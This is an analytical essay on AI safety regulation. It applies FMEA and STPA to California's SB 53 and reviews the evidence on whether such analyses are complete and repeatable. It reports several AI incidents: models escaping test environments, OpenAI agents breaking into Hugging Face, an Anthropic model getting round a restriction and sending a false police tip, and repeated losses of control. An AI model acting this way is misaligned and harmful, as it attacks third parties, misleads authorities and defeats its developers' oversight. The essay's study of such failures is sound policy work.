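Anthropic and the police could have noticed the problem sooner, but Anthropic missed what the model it was running had done, and the police had no reason to think the tip they received came from an AI company's model. Hugging Face caught its intruders because hundreds of agents attacked it for days. A single false message among many is much easier to miss, so basing the detection rating on the Hugging Face attack would make small incidents look easier to notice than they are.

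Anthropic probably had no legal duty to report the tip. A small model like Haiku 4.5 may well fall below SB 53's compute threshold, and a tip in a spam folder would not have counted as a critical safety incident. Even if it had, the reporting deadline would not have started until Anthropic noticed the tip.

The EU's definition of a serious incident requires serious harm, such as a death, major disruption to critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights, and the tip caused no such harm. Laws against false police reports generally apply to people who know the report is false, and there is no suggestion that anyone at Anthropic knew the tip was false.

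Not every false tip needs a report to the state, but the lack of rules for repeated incidents is a more serious gap. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 and the EU Act, which found that neither requires developers to report near misses or has a way to add up related incidents that are individually too small to count. In most of Anthropic's cases, Claude got round a restriction. An official who saw only the Philadelphia tip would probably have dismissed it as a prank, but the whole set would have pointed to a fault that could matter more in a stronger model.

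### The remedies on offer

In 2026 California enacted two laws that bring in outside experts. Senate Bill 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI systems for safety. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. After the summer's incidents, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on both and asked a group of experts how to strengthen the safety laws. The state published the resulting recommendations on 18 November.

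| Remedy | Status | Failure it addresses | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent verification organisations (SB 813) | Enacted | Officials cannot judge a developer's safety evidence | Verifiers win business by being lenient |
| Register of auditors (AB 1405) | Enacted | Auditors depend on the companies they audit | A developer hires no auditor |
| State baseline standards | Recommended | Developers write the rules they must follow | The state lacks experts to write good ones |
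| Independent testing at every stage | Recommended | Nobody outside the company checks a model before release | Developers limit what testers can see |
| Wider incident reporting | Recommended | Serious events fall outside the legal definition | The developer does not notice the event |
| Emergency shutdown orders | Recommended | Officials who learn of a danger cannot stop it | The order comes after the harm |

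SB 813 resembles the "regulatory markets" that Hadfield and Clark proposed, and Hadfield was one of the experts advising the state in November. Under either scheme, officials would still need enough expertise to recognise a bad verifier.

New York's Comptroller found that some auditors of hiring software may not have been independent, a problem the auditor register addresses. But most New York employers had published no audit, and a register does nothing about companies that never hire an auditor. The November recommendation to make independent testing compulsory would fill that gap.

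State standards would address the Midas Project's complaint most directly. If the state decided which risks a developer had to assess and publish, OpenAI could not answer an accusation by pointing to a different policy of its own, and a company could no longer escape a rule by rewriting it. According to the Governor of California's summary, the standards would apply to all AI companies, so a model trained with little compute would not be exempt. But the state would have to set the standards and keep them current, and California would have to compete with the companies for people who could do that work.

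Wider reporting would bring in events like the Hugging Face attack, and perhaps the Philadelphia tip if the state included near misses. Officials would also have to pick out the serious cases quickly from many more reports, since OpenAI alone had more than 80 losses of control to report. Even a perfect definition of what to report would not have shortened Anthropic's two-month delay, because a developer cannot report what it has not noticed. Compulsory testing and monitoring by outsiders during training would do more to shorten such delays.

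The power to order a shutdown would fill the largest gap in SB 53, which lets the Office of Emergency Services receive a warning but not act on it. The recommendations would also require each company to develop a shutdown procedure for its models and have it verified, so that officials would not issue an order that nobody knew how to carry out. In July, an order would have come too late to stop the attack, though it could have halted OpenAI's other experiments. Preventing the attack would have required someone to notice the earlier escapes.

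## Which failures the rows caught, and which combinations they left out

By early December 2026, nearly two years of events could be compared with the table drawn up for the end of 2024. The law in that table is imaginary, so the score for each row comes from real rules that share the relevant part. A failure "happened" if such a rule failed in the way the row describes. It "partly happened" if it took a weaker form or occurred under a different kind of rule, such as New York City's hiring law. "Untested" means no rule had the part in question or nobody has evidence either way.

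The scores cover only the failure itself, not its worst effect. For instance, nobody has shown that any frontier model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations was dangerous.

| Failure mode | Place by RPN | Score | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability gained outside the counted run | 1 | Untested | No public case of a model below a threshold becoming dangerous this way |
| Agency relies on the applicant | 2 | Partly happened | California's large developers write the safety rules they must follow |
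| Agency cannot judge the evidence | 3 | Partly happened | New York City's department found one problem where state auditors found at least 17 |
| Report not filed | 4 | Partly happened | Some New York employers paid for an audit and did not publish it |
| Miscounted compute | 5 | Untested | No authority can check a developer's count independently |
| Report not acted on | 6 | Partly happened | Most of the auditors' test complaints never reached the New York department |
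| Algorithms overtake the number | 7= | Happened | Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models below 10^26 |
| Agency will not revoke | 7= | Untested | No American agency licenses frontier models |
| Number left unchanged | 9 | Happened | California still used 10^26 after frontier models had fallen below it |
| Agency decides too slowly | 10 | Untested | No licences to decide on |
| Too many models caught | 11 | Did not happen | At 10^26 the problem was the reverse |
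| Duty withdrawn | 12 | Happened | President Trump revoked the federal reporting order in January 2025 |

The table was better at listing failures than at ranking them. Only one of the twelve clearly did not happen, but the three that clearly did were all in the lower half of the RPN ranking. Sorting by severity first does somewhat better, placing them fourth, sixth and eighth. The occurrence ratings were little help, since those three failures scored 9, 7 and 3 while the one that did not happen scored 8. Twelve rows are too few to prove much, and the untested rows may turn out to be ranked correctly.

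### Right rows, wrong ratings

The least accurate rating was the detection score of 3 for algorithms overtaking the threshold, which assumed that an agency would probably notice the progress. Developers kept their compute totals secret, and the public learned the truth from a voluntary disclosure after Anthropic had released most of the models concerned. A detection rating of 8 would have been fairer and would have raised the RPN to 8 × 9 × 8 = 576, the highest in the table.

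The row on the unchanged number had the same problem. Detection scored 2 because anyone can see that the number has not changed, but knowing that it should change requires the secret compute totals. A detection score of 8 would have raised the row's RPN from 112 to 448. One mistaken assumption had lowered two scores, and the table's layout does not show that they are connected.

The occurrence rating of 3 for the withdrawn duty was reasonable for a duty set by a statute that only a legislature could repeal. It would have been far too low for the real duty, which rested on an executive order that the president-elect opposed.

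The analyst also expected rising budgets to push too many models over the line. The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (October 2025) still predicted that more models could cross the threshold, and presented the state's yearly review as an answer to that "scope creep". It also noted that California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Counting them deals with part of the top-ranked row, but software tools and better prompts improve ability without any more training compute.

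The table had no row for two failures of 2026. The Hugging Face attack did not meet California's definition of an incident, and developers twice failed to notice what their own models had done. A more careful analyst could have found both by applying the military's prompts to the reporting clause and asking whether the duty could fail to operate or operate too late. These omissions are faults in one table, so they are weak evidence about whether a longer table of the same kind would have been enough.

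### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed STPA because she thought longer tables would not be enough. Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in the *STPA Handbook* that FMEA and similar methods divide a system into parts, study each part alone, and then combine the results. This works if the parts operate independently, behave alone as they do together, and do not affect one another through feedback, but these conditions do not hold in many accidents.

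One of their examples comes from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off, as every parked car on a ferry does. When the boats docked, the rental cars would not start, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived, even though the device and the ferries had both worked as intended.

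STPA has four steps:

1. **Define the purpose.** The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, then the hazards, meaning states of the whole system that could lead to a loss. They turn each hazard round into a constraint that the system must satisfy.
2. **Draw the control structure.** They set out who controls what, with commands running down the page and feedback running up.
3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** For each command, they ask how it could produce a hazard.
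4. **Explain them.** They work out why a controller might act unsafely, for example because of missing or misleading feedback, and why others might not carry out a sound command.

In the third step, the analyst considers four ways a control action can be unsafe: the controller doesn't give it when the system needs it; gives it when it would do harm; gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order; or, for actions that last, stops too soon or continues too long. Leveson and Thomas say these four categories are provably complete. Their claim covers the types of error, though, and an analyst must still think of the circumstances in which each one would matter.

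The handbook requires analysts to name those circumstances. A threshold of 10^26 operations was a reasonable way to pick out a new generation of models in 2024 but a poor one in 2026, even though the threshold had not changed. The handbook also forbids analysts to leave out an unsafe action because a safeguard exists. An FAA analyst who followed that rule could not have used the existence of an oversight office as a reason to dismiss unreported hazards at Boeing.

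### California as a control structure

For California's SB 53, the loss is the catastrophe that the act defines, with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A suitable hazard is that a model that could cause such a loss is running and nobody outside its developer can detect the danger and stop it. The corresponding constraint is that somebody outside the developer must be able to detect the danger and stop it.

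The chain of control runs from the legislature, through three state bodies, to the developer and finally the model.

| Level | What it can do to the levels below | What it learns from them |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature and governor | Define the covered models, set duties and penalties, fund the agencies | Yearly advice on definitions and a yearly summary of incidents, both due to start in January 2027 |
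| Department of Technology | Nothing directly, since it only advises the legislature | Input from stakeholders, and thresholds used elsewhere |
| Office of Emergency Services | Run the reporting channels and pass reports on | Incident reports, summaries of the risks of internal use, reports from the public |
| Attorney general | Investigate, and sue large developers | Published safety frameworks, warnings from employees, press reports, answers to subpoenas |
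| Developer | Train, restrict, monitor or shut down the model | Test results and records of the model's activity |
| Model | Acts on other people's systems | |

Leveson and Thomas write that drawing such a chart can make flaws "painfully obvious", such as feedback that goes to someone who cannot act on it. The Office of Emergency Services is in that position, since it receives the reports but cannot order a developer to do anything. The Department of Technology advises on which models the law should cover, but it sees incident reports only if the office chooses to pass them on.

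The next table applies the four kinds of unsafe action to four of the commands in the chain.

| Control action | Not given | Wrongly given | Given at the wrong time | Stopped too early or kept too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature defines covered models | A dangerous model falls outside every definition | Harmless models flood the office with reports | A new definition takes effect after the models it was meant for are in use | The 10^26 figure stays after frontier models drop below it |
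| Office passes on a report | Another authority never hears of a weakness in its own systems | The report gives attackers a usable method | The warning arrives after the harm | Does not apply to a single message |
| Attorney general sues | A developer breaks its framework without consequence | A suit over a specific promise teaches developers to make vague ones | Judgment comes years after the danger | The state settles before the developer has changed its practices |
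| Developer restrains a model | A model under test reaches the open internet | A shutdown cuts off hospitals that rely on the model | The developer steps in after another company has told it of the attack | Close monitoring ends when the model goes on sale |

Several of these cells describe what happened in 2026. In the Hugging Face case, the failures in the cells on the open internet and on late intervention both occurred. The handbook repeatedly asks which component failed, but for SB 53's reporting system there is no obvious answer. OpenAI had no duty to report the attack to the state, the Office of Emergency Services was right that the attack fell outside the act, and the Department of Technology's first review was not due for another five months. Yet the state depended on a company's blog post to learn that AI agents had broken into another business.

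### One definition under every duty

The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* sets out SB 53's definitions. A large frontier developer must be a frontier developer, and a frontier developer must have trained, or started to train, a frontier model. Both definitions therefore depend on the meaning of "frontier model", which depends on a threshold of 10^26 operations.

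Four duties depend on that figure. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks of using models internally. Every frontier developer must report incidents and, before releasing a frontier model, publish a transparency report. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the transparency report covers the model's intended uses and restrictions and the role of any outside evaluators. A developer whose models all stay below the figure has none of these duties. A large developer with one model above the figure must publish a framework, but it does not have to report incidents involving its other models to the state.

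Suppose each of the four duties had a 20 per cent chance of failing to reveal a dangerous model. If the failures were independent, all four would fail together 0.16 per cent of the time (0.2^4). Now suppose that half of all dangerous models fall below the threshold that triggers all four duties. All four then fail together at least half the time, however well developers comply. This is a common-cause failure, like that of the two smoke alarms with batteries bought on the same day. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar case on a passenger aircraft in 2013, when a faulty battery also cut power to the equipment for clearing its smoke.

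A table can record this interaction in one row for the definition, with all four duties in the effect column. The 2024 table came close, since it recorded that nobody would examine a dangerous model below the threshold. The analyst's mistake was to score the other rows as though the model were always in scope. A missing report was given a severity of 7 because the agency had already licensed the model and knew about it. If the threshold had failed too, the agency would not have known about the model, and the severity would have been 8.

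The remedy is to give the duties different triggers. A duty to report any event in which a model breaks into an outside system would not depend on a compute threshold, so it would still apply if an outdated threshold no longer triggered the other duties.

### A review without evidence

The Department of Technology's yearly review is supposed to correct the definition. The statute (text on CounselStack) requires the department to consider thresholds in international standards and federal rules, along with stakeholder input. Incidents involving models below the threshold are the best evidence that the threshold is too high, but developers do not have to report them.

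Suppose California has ten serious incidents every year. In the first year, eight involve models above the threshold, so developers report eight. As training becomes more efficient, the number above the threshold falls to four and then to one. Someone who saw only the reports would conclude that AI was becoming safer, when there were still ten incidents a year and the threshold was excluding more of them. In STPA's terms, the reviewers' "process model", their picture of what they control, becomes less accurate each year.

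In 2026 the correction came from outside this process. On 18 September, amid alarm over the summer's incidents, Governor Newsom ordered new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He cited dozens of recent escapes from test environments, which the public knew about mainly because companies had disclosed them. The state published its recommendations two months later, before the department's first review was due.

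ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, had predicted something like this a year earlier. It argued that enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions because the act contains no systematic check on compliance. Those channels partly worked, but they are more likely to catch events that someone outside the company notices, as Hugging Face did. The state had to issue a subpoena to learn how often OpenAI had lost control of its agents.

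Even a well-informed correction will be slow. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026), but Californian bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). A bill passed in 2027 would ordinarily apply from January 2028, 27 months after SB 53 became law. If efficiency triples every year, the compute needed for a fixed capability would fall about twelvefold over those 27 months.

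An extra row could have covered part of this. Its item would be the yearly review, its failure mode a recommendation of the wrong threshold, and its cause that the reviewers see no incidents below the current threshold. An analyst would find that row by asking where the reviewers get their information. That question is optional in FMEA but required in STPA, because the STPA chart must show the feedback each controller receives.

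The row would still show the failure as a single step from cause to effect, but the bad recommendation keeps the threshold in place, which hides more incidents, and the hidden incidents make the next recommendation worse. Each occurrence makes the next more likely, so no fixed occurrence rating is right for this failure.

### A lower threshold and a small staff

The row with the highest RPN in the 2024 table listed the action "lower the number tenfold", and Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. Covering more models would send more reports to an office whose main work is responding to disasters, and the number of reports might grow much faster than the number of specialists who can read them.

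Suppose the office can study 40 reports a year properly. At the old threshold it receives 30, of which three are serious, and it studies them all. At the new one it receives 90, of which six are serious. If staff picked reports at random, they would study 44 per cent of them, including on average 2.7 of the six serious ones. That is slightly fewer serious reports than they studied at the old threshold, even though developers submitted twice as many.

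The result reverses if staff can recognise a serious report at a glance, since they could then find all six. The result therefore depends on sorting, and according to *Trust but Verify*, California still has to decide how to sort incident information. The bill on self-improving AI would add to the office's workload. Focal News reports that it would require monthly safety reports from the five laboratories it targets, or 60 a year. Independent verifiers would check these, but the office would have to reset the caps on computing power every quarter.

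Analysts normally rescore a row after choosing an action, to see how far its RPN has fallen, but they seldom rescore the other rows. An easy fix is to add a column headed "rows this action makes worse". That column would have linked the lower threshold to the rows on judging evidence, slow decisions and reports nobody acts on. An analyst could then have combined actions, for example by lowering the threshold only once the office has enough staff to sort the extra reports.

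### Four authorities with one source

All of the state's controllers learn about frontier models largely from the companies that make them. The Office of Emergency Services reads the developers' reports, and the attorney general compares the developers' conduct with frameworks they wrote. The Department of Technology hears from stakeholders, and the developers know the most of any of them. The legislature relies on the other three.

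*Trust but Verify* presents this as a deliberate bargain, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence while public bodies check their claims. So far, the checking has lagged behind. Moses notes that no Californian law requires a developer to undergo an audit. Audits under SB 813 are voluntary, though a court may treat one as relevant to a company's liability, and the state has until May 2027 to set criteria for approving verifiers. The register of auditors under AB 1405 starts in 2029.

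Four reviewers could catch one another's mistakes if each gathered their own evidence, but if they share a source, they will tend to repeat its mistakes. Before the subpoena, reviewers sharing a source would all have counted 27 losses of control at OpenAI, a third of the true number, and their agreement would have seemed to confirm that count.

The 2024 table included this failure. "Agency relies on the applicant" had the second-highest RPN, and its recommended action, having an outside laboratory repeat some of the applicant's tests, resembles what the state proposed in November. But the analyst had listed it under the licence, and California has no licence. The same dependence also appeared in the scope review, the incident desk and the attorney general's office. One row with the cause "developers are the only source of information" could cover all of them, provided that someone had first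 checked where else the cause applied.

### When Washington withdraws

The last effect listed in the row on withdrawn duties was an agency that no longer hears about incidents. The row left out the states, which began to fill the gap. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted frontier AI laws, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

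Spreading the work among states helps because their rules differ, so one may cover a model that another misses, as New York does by extending its law to some distilled models. But each state needs its own specialists, and all of them must recruit from the small pool that developers also hire from. A company may also have to report the same incident several times in different forms.

CSIS says that the federal government has also actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, and Moses notes that a Justice Department task force on AI litigation is targeting California's laws. SB 53 nevertheless provides for coordination with federal rules. California's Department of Technology must align its recommended definitions with federal ones where that suits the act's purposes. According to the text on CounselStack, the Office of Emergency Services can also designate federal incident-reporting rules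 that are at least as strict as the state's, which developers can then follow instead. By late 2026 there was no federal frontier law for either provision to apply to.

A longer table could have included this by adding a row for the connection between state and federal rules, with "the federal rule does not exist" and "the federal government sues" as failure modes. FMEA allows such a row, but its occurrence would be hard to rate, since an analyst writing for one state has little basis for guessing what the next president will do.

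In STPA, Leveson and Thomas put anything the designers cannot control outside the system's boundary and assume the worst about it, as a nuclear engineer assumes that the wind will blow towards the city. A Californian analyst using this method would have planned for a hostile federal government without having to decide how likely one was. This is useful when preparation costs little, but if every worst case needs its own budget, somebody still has to estimate the odds.

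### How many more rows?

An engineer defending FMEA could fairly object that a table could have included all five of these interactions. A row for a shared cause would have covered the nested definitions and the reliance on developers, and a column for side effects would have covered the extra workload. Ordinary rows could have covered the under-resourced review and the missing federal rule.

The engineer could also add rows for interfaces, where one part passes something to another. The California chart has six levels and so 15 possible pairs, of which about ten involve a real exchange of orders or information. Applying the military's six prompts to each of the ten gives about 60 rows, which an analyst could finish in a few days. One row would be "the Office of Emergency Services does not pass reports to the Department of Technology", the failure that leaves the review short of evidence.

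The two methods look much alike here, because the military's prompts overlap heavily with STPA's four kinds of unsafe action. But the older prompts leave out actions that someone carries out perfectly in circumstances where they do harm, such as disabling a rental car on a ferry. To catch these, the analyst needs a function sentence that describes the purpose of the whole system.

A system-level FMEA treats the entire regime as one item. Its function might be "the state learns of a dangerous model in time to stop it". Writing that sentence down in 2025 would have exposed the Hugging Face problem, since SB 53 gave no state body the power to stop a model. A top-level table of five or six such sentences is worth having, but it shows that something is missing without showing where, so somebody must still trace each failure down through the levels.

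Combinations are harder to catch. The twelve original rows make 66 pairs, which an analyst could consider in 11 hours at ten minutes each. The 220 groups of three would take 37 hours, and all 4,083 combinations of two or more rows would take about 680. Almost all of that time would go on meaningless combinations, such as a slow licence and a miscounted training run. Checking pairs would have been enough to catch the lower threshold combined with the small staff. The starved review involves at least three conditions: an outdated threshold, a reporting duty tied to it, and a reviewer who depends on the reports. An analyst who stopped at pairs would probably have missed it, and one who continued would have had to pick it out from hundreds of others. Meanwhile, developers would have adapted to whatever the law measured, and some of the rows would no longer have applied.

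The size of STPA's advantage over older methods is less clear than the handbook suggests. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes the older methods found and many more, in less time and for less money. But Leveson devised the method, so independent comparisons would be stronger evidence. The chart in the California analysis also benefits from hindsight, because an analyst who has read about Hugging Face knows which arrows to inspect.

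*GPS-Bench* roughly tests a related question, whether it helps to study a policy's actors one by one. It had language models predict how AI rules would affect different groups, either by considering the whole case at once or by treating each actor separately and letting the actors exchange messages. Separating the actors did not beat the best single model, but it revealed more of the mechanism, such as which groups would join forces. If the same is true of human analysts, a control chart may be more useful for explaining a failure than for predicting it.

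The basic STPA method also does not estimate how likely each finding is, which legislators need to know. Analysts can still rank findings by how bad the loss would be, because every finding traces back to a loss. Some practitioners combine the approaches. Berger's *STPA Guide*, a manual from the Finnish research institute VTT, adds optional extensions to the standard steps and lists the risk priority number among its keywords.

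For a law, it makes sense to draw the control chart first and then turn each unsafe action into a row with a cause, an existing control and an owner. The California chart yields 15 unsafe actions. Adding them to the original 12 rows would make a table of at most 27 rows, which a legislative committee could still read before voting.

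## Tests of how complete and repeatable such enumeration is

A table of 27 rows helps a committee only if it contains most of the failures that matter and another competent team would have written roughly the same one. Researchers have tested FMEA in hospitals for both completeness and repeatability. Others have applied FMEA and STPA to AI products. One group has sorted the failures of laws and other governance measures into types and checked its labels against official inquiries.

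### Two teams, one hospital process

The best-known test of repeatability is by Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2009), in *Is failure mode and effect analysis reliable?* They recruited two teams from two large teaching hospitals in the same English health-service trust. Both teams analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team mapped the process, listed what could go wrong, scored the failures and recommended changes. Westgard (2012) compares the results in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, an essay for medical laboratories.

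| | Team 1 | Team 2 | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | About 50 | About 50 | 17 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |
| Sum of all RPNs | 1,165 | 4,518 | |

The average failure had an RPN of about 23 on one team's list and about 90 on the other's. The teams also disagreed about which five failures were most important, so a manager who could fund only five fixes would have chosen different ones depending on which list they used.

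The overlap allows a rough estimate of how many failures both teams missed. Biologists count fish in a lake by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Here, Team 2 found 17 of Team 1's 50 failures, or 34 per cent. If Team 2 was equally good at finding all the others, its own 50 were also about 34 per cent of the total:

50 × 50 / 17 ≈ 147

Together the teams listed 83 different failures, leaving an estimated 64 that neither listed. At that rate, it would take six teams to find 90% of the failures. The true total is probably higher than this estimate, because both teams will tend to find the same obvious failures. But it could be lower if the teams described some of the same failures in different words.

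Six teams would take a lot of staff time. In published health-care studies, an average of eight people met eight times for an hour and a half, or 96 person-hours for one analysis. Westgard quotes these figures from *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?* (2012), a later article by the same three researchers, Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber.

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* also compared the teams' lists with 22 incidents involving the two antibiotics that staff had reported between 2006 and 2009. Nine were of kinds that neither team had listed, and in seven of those nine a patient had missed a dose. This was the most common failure in the reports and one of the simplest to imagine. The military's prompts and STPA both include asking what happens if an action does not take place, so either would probably have identified it.

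The teams' scores matched the reports no better. The teams expected most of the failures to recur at least monthly, while the staff who had reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. Hospital staff do not report every mistake, so the teams may have estimated frequency more accurately. But under-reporting cannot explain why both lists left out the missed doses.

Individuals within one team disagree as well. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a British lung radiotherapy centre scored 34 failures separately, and for 17 of these their scores differed by more than five points on at least one scale. In the 2024 table, an error of that size in one detection score was enough to change which row came first. In *Real-time gated proton therapy*, individual raters' RPNs ran from 1 to 300 but the averages ran only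 from 7 to 142, so the averages alone don't show how far apart the raters were.

Shebl and her colleagues still found the method useful for helping a team understand a process, but they advised hospitals not to rely on it alone to set priorities.

### FMEA and STPA on the same AI product

If one team's FMEA misses so much, a second method may help more than a second team. In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues applied both FMEA and STPA to a product that generates images from text. They interviewed eight people who build or evaluate such systems and held workshops with 15 artists who use them. They then analysed three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with filters for unsafe content, and an artist's use of the finished product.

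FMEA produced 22, 14 and 11 failures at the three stages, and STPA produced 22, 16 and 9 unsafe control actions, a total of 47 for each method. Both methods found that a filter meant to remove foreign words might also remove new English ones. Since new words often come from marginalised groups, the product might then serve artists from those groups badly.

FMEA was especially thorough about processes with definite steps. The data preparation had six filtering steps, and the analysts asked whether each might do nothing, too little or too much. That gave 18 of the 22 failures, and the other four came from filters behaving in unintended ways.

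STPA also found failures in coordination between people. For example, the ethics team might send its filtering requirements to the product team too late, or the product team might choose the wrong limits for the model because it never saw what the final filter was blocking. Rismani and colleagues point out that researchers seldom discuss such failures, partly because companies keep their internal processes confidential.

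One person led both analyses in this comparison, spending 10 to 12 hours on each method at each stage, so ideas from one could easily have carried over to the other. The researchers call the work illustrative and warn that the results depend on how an analyst sets the scope. They had no later incidents to compare with the lists, so the study shows that STPA prompts different ideas but not that those ideas are more accurate. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) had already described the two methods as complementary.

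*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied STPA to a frontier developer's internal use of an AI model and concluded that it can find causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. The paper compared STPA with unstructured analysis, a lower bar than FMEA, because the leading developers' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but no systematic method. STPA also relies on the analyst's judgement and takes staff time. To find out whether it is worth the effort, Mylius recommends a pilot in which one or two people analyse a single threat and the company compares their findings with the risks it already knew about. At Google, two engineers using STPA part-time for five months found defects in an existing service. Google judged in hindsight that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

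Some of this should carry over to laws, since the failures that STPA added, such as late requirements and missing feedback, resemble those in the Californian control chart. But a law is harder to analyse than an image generator, because developers may redesign their training to stay below a threshold. Analysts can interview the people who built a product, but to analyse a law they would need information from the developers it regulates, who may prefer not to give it.

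Checking a failure table against incident reports, as the hospital researchers did, would also work badly for California. Hospital staff could report a missed dose whether or not anyone had foreseen it, but SB 53 reports cover only events that fit the act's definitions, so they would reveal few of the failures those definitions cause.

### Seven ways a rule can fail

The nearest direct test for rules is in the appendices of *GPS-Bench* (September 2026). *GPS-Bench* collected 57 cases, 30 of them from older fields such as nuclear weapons, finance, aviation and public health, and assigned each to one of seven types of failure. The appendices describe an earlier version of the system, and the paper does not present most of that version's results as current findings.

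| Type | How the rule fails | One of the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign free-riding | The actor who matters is outside the country's jurisdiction | Ships that register abroad to avoid rules |
| Enforcement gap | The breach is visible, but nobody has the power to act | The revoked US order on AI reporting |
| Capability leakage | The holder of a dangerous capability loses control of it | A. Q. Khan's trade in nuclear technology |
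| Open-weight proliferation | Anyone can copy a published model, and nobody can recall it | The spread of Llama's weights in 2023 |
| Governance lag | The danger changes faster than the institution responds | The late declaration of an Ebola emergency |
| Rivalry acceleration | Rivals cannot check each other's restraint, so all speed up | The Anglo-German naval race |
| Systemic dependency | Many users rely on one component and have no backup | The 2003 blackout in north-eastern America |

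Each case is a chain from a gap in the rule, through the failed safeguard, to the harm. The last step is to name the one safeguard whose repair would have prevented the harm. Two of the researchers' worked examples concern reporting duties.

In one, a law requires domestic cloud providers to report large training runs:

1. The duty applies only to providers in the country.
2. A developer rents computers abroad instead.
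3. No domestic provider has anything to report.
4. The run goes ahead without the government knowing.

The researchers classify this as foreign free-riding. The missing safeguard is wider legal coverage, and higher fines would not help because they affect only providers the law already reaches. The researchers recommend reporting agreements with other countries, or identity checks on cloud customers that still apply when the developer is abroad.

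In the other, a law requires developers to report serious incidents to a public authority:

1. The law says what developers must report but not what the authority may do about it.
2. A developer reports an incident and keeps the system running.
3. The authority has no power to order a pause.
4. The harm continues with the authority's full knowledge.

Because the gap is in enforcement, more detailed forms or a lower reporting threshold would only give the authority more information it could not act on. The researchers would therefore pair the report with a power to pause the system or cut off its computing. In November, California's experts similarly recommended emergency shutdown orders.

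Neither example matches what went wrong in 2026. Anthropic's models fell below the threshold without anyone moving a run abroad, and OpenAI had no duty to report the Hugging Face attack. The incident example starts from a report, so, like the 2024 table, it assumes that the reporting duty applies.

The seven types show how narrow the 2024 table was, since seven of its twelve rows belong to just two types. The overtaken number, the unchanged number and the ability gained after training are cases of governance lag. The unused report, the unrevoked licence, the withdrawn duty and the reliance on the applicant are enforcement gaps. The other five types have no row in the table, though some were familiar by 2024. Anderljung and colleagues, for example, had warned that someone could steal a model before its release. The types also omit thresholds that catch too many harmless models, because every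 type ends in a catastrophe.

### Inquiries and incident reports as answer keys

*GPS-Bench* tested its labels against 11 failures that official bodies had investigated, including the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the Fukushima nuclear accident. It treated the safeguard that each official report blamed as the right answer. A language model given neutral facts about each case, without the official conclusion, named the same safeguard in 8 of the 11. The paper's own labels covered eight of the cases and matched the official answer in four, while the model matched it in five of those eight.

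The model's other three successes were scandals over automated systems, such as the Dutch childcare-benefits algorithm and the British Post Office's Horizon software. In all three, the official answer was that nobody had independently checked the system's output. Someone who gave that answer every time would have been right in 4 of the 11 cases. The model had probably also read about these well-known inquiries during training. The researchers warn that the sample is too small to give an estimate.

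The disagreements stem as much from having to choose one cause as from the labels. For Fukushima and the 2003 blackout, the researchers blamed a lack of backup, while the inquiries blamed weak enforcement. Both explanations can be true, because a large accident usually happens only when several safeguards fail. A failure table avoids the choice, since each safeguard can have its own row.

The researchers also used 26 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. They applied fixed rules to assign each report an expected failure type and an expected broken safeguard, then classified the reports again without seeing those answers. The expected type was among the two ranked likeliest in 20 reports. It was ranked first in 12, while always choosing the most common type would have matched 10. The exact safeguard matched in only 5 of those 12 reports and in none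 of the others.

An analyst can therefore predict that a rule will have an enforcement gap, for example, with more confidence than they can predict which repair would close it. This is a difficulty for failure tables, because the action column depends on identifying the exact safeguard.

When the researchers repeated the exercise and allowed the answer "other", only 7 of the 26 reports fitted any of the seven types. The rest included biased products, a crash by a self-driving vehicle and a wrongful arrest. The researchers consider this correct because their types describe failures of rules, not every harm from a product. But it weakens the earlier result, since most of the 20 apparent matches must have come from reports that fitted no type.

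The boundary is also hard to draw. One of the rejected reports described an error by a welfare algorithm, but in the test against inquiries the Dutch childcare algorithm was counted as a failure of checking. A legislator might well want both on the list. New York's hiring law exists because biased software can be a problem for regulators as well as for its makers.

### Language models on both sides

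Several of the other tests compare one language model's judgement with another's. In the strictest, a model tried to refute each step of all 57 chains, and it rejected at least one step in every chain. When the researchers gave it the reasoning behind each step, it accepted every step in 27 chains. They then gave a different model the chains without that reasoning and asked it to assign the labels itself, and it agreed with every step in 36 chains. The researchers point out that this measures agreement between models that have both seen the coded chain, which is easier than working out the failure from raw facts.

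The researchers are also inconsistent about who coded the cases. They write in one place that people wrote every row by hand from a named source, and in another that a Claude model coded the chains. Another Claude model reached the 36 agreements, so the two models may tend to judge cases the same way.

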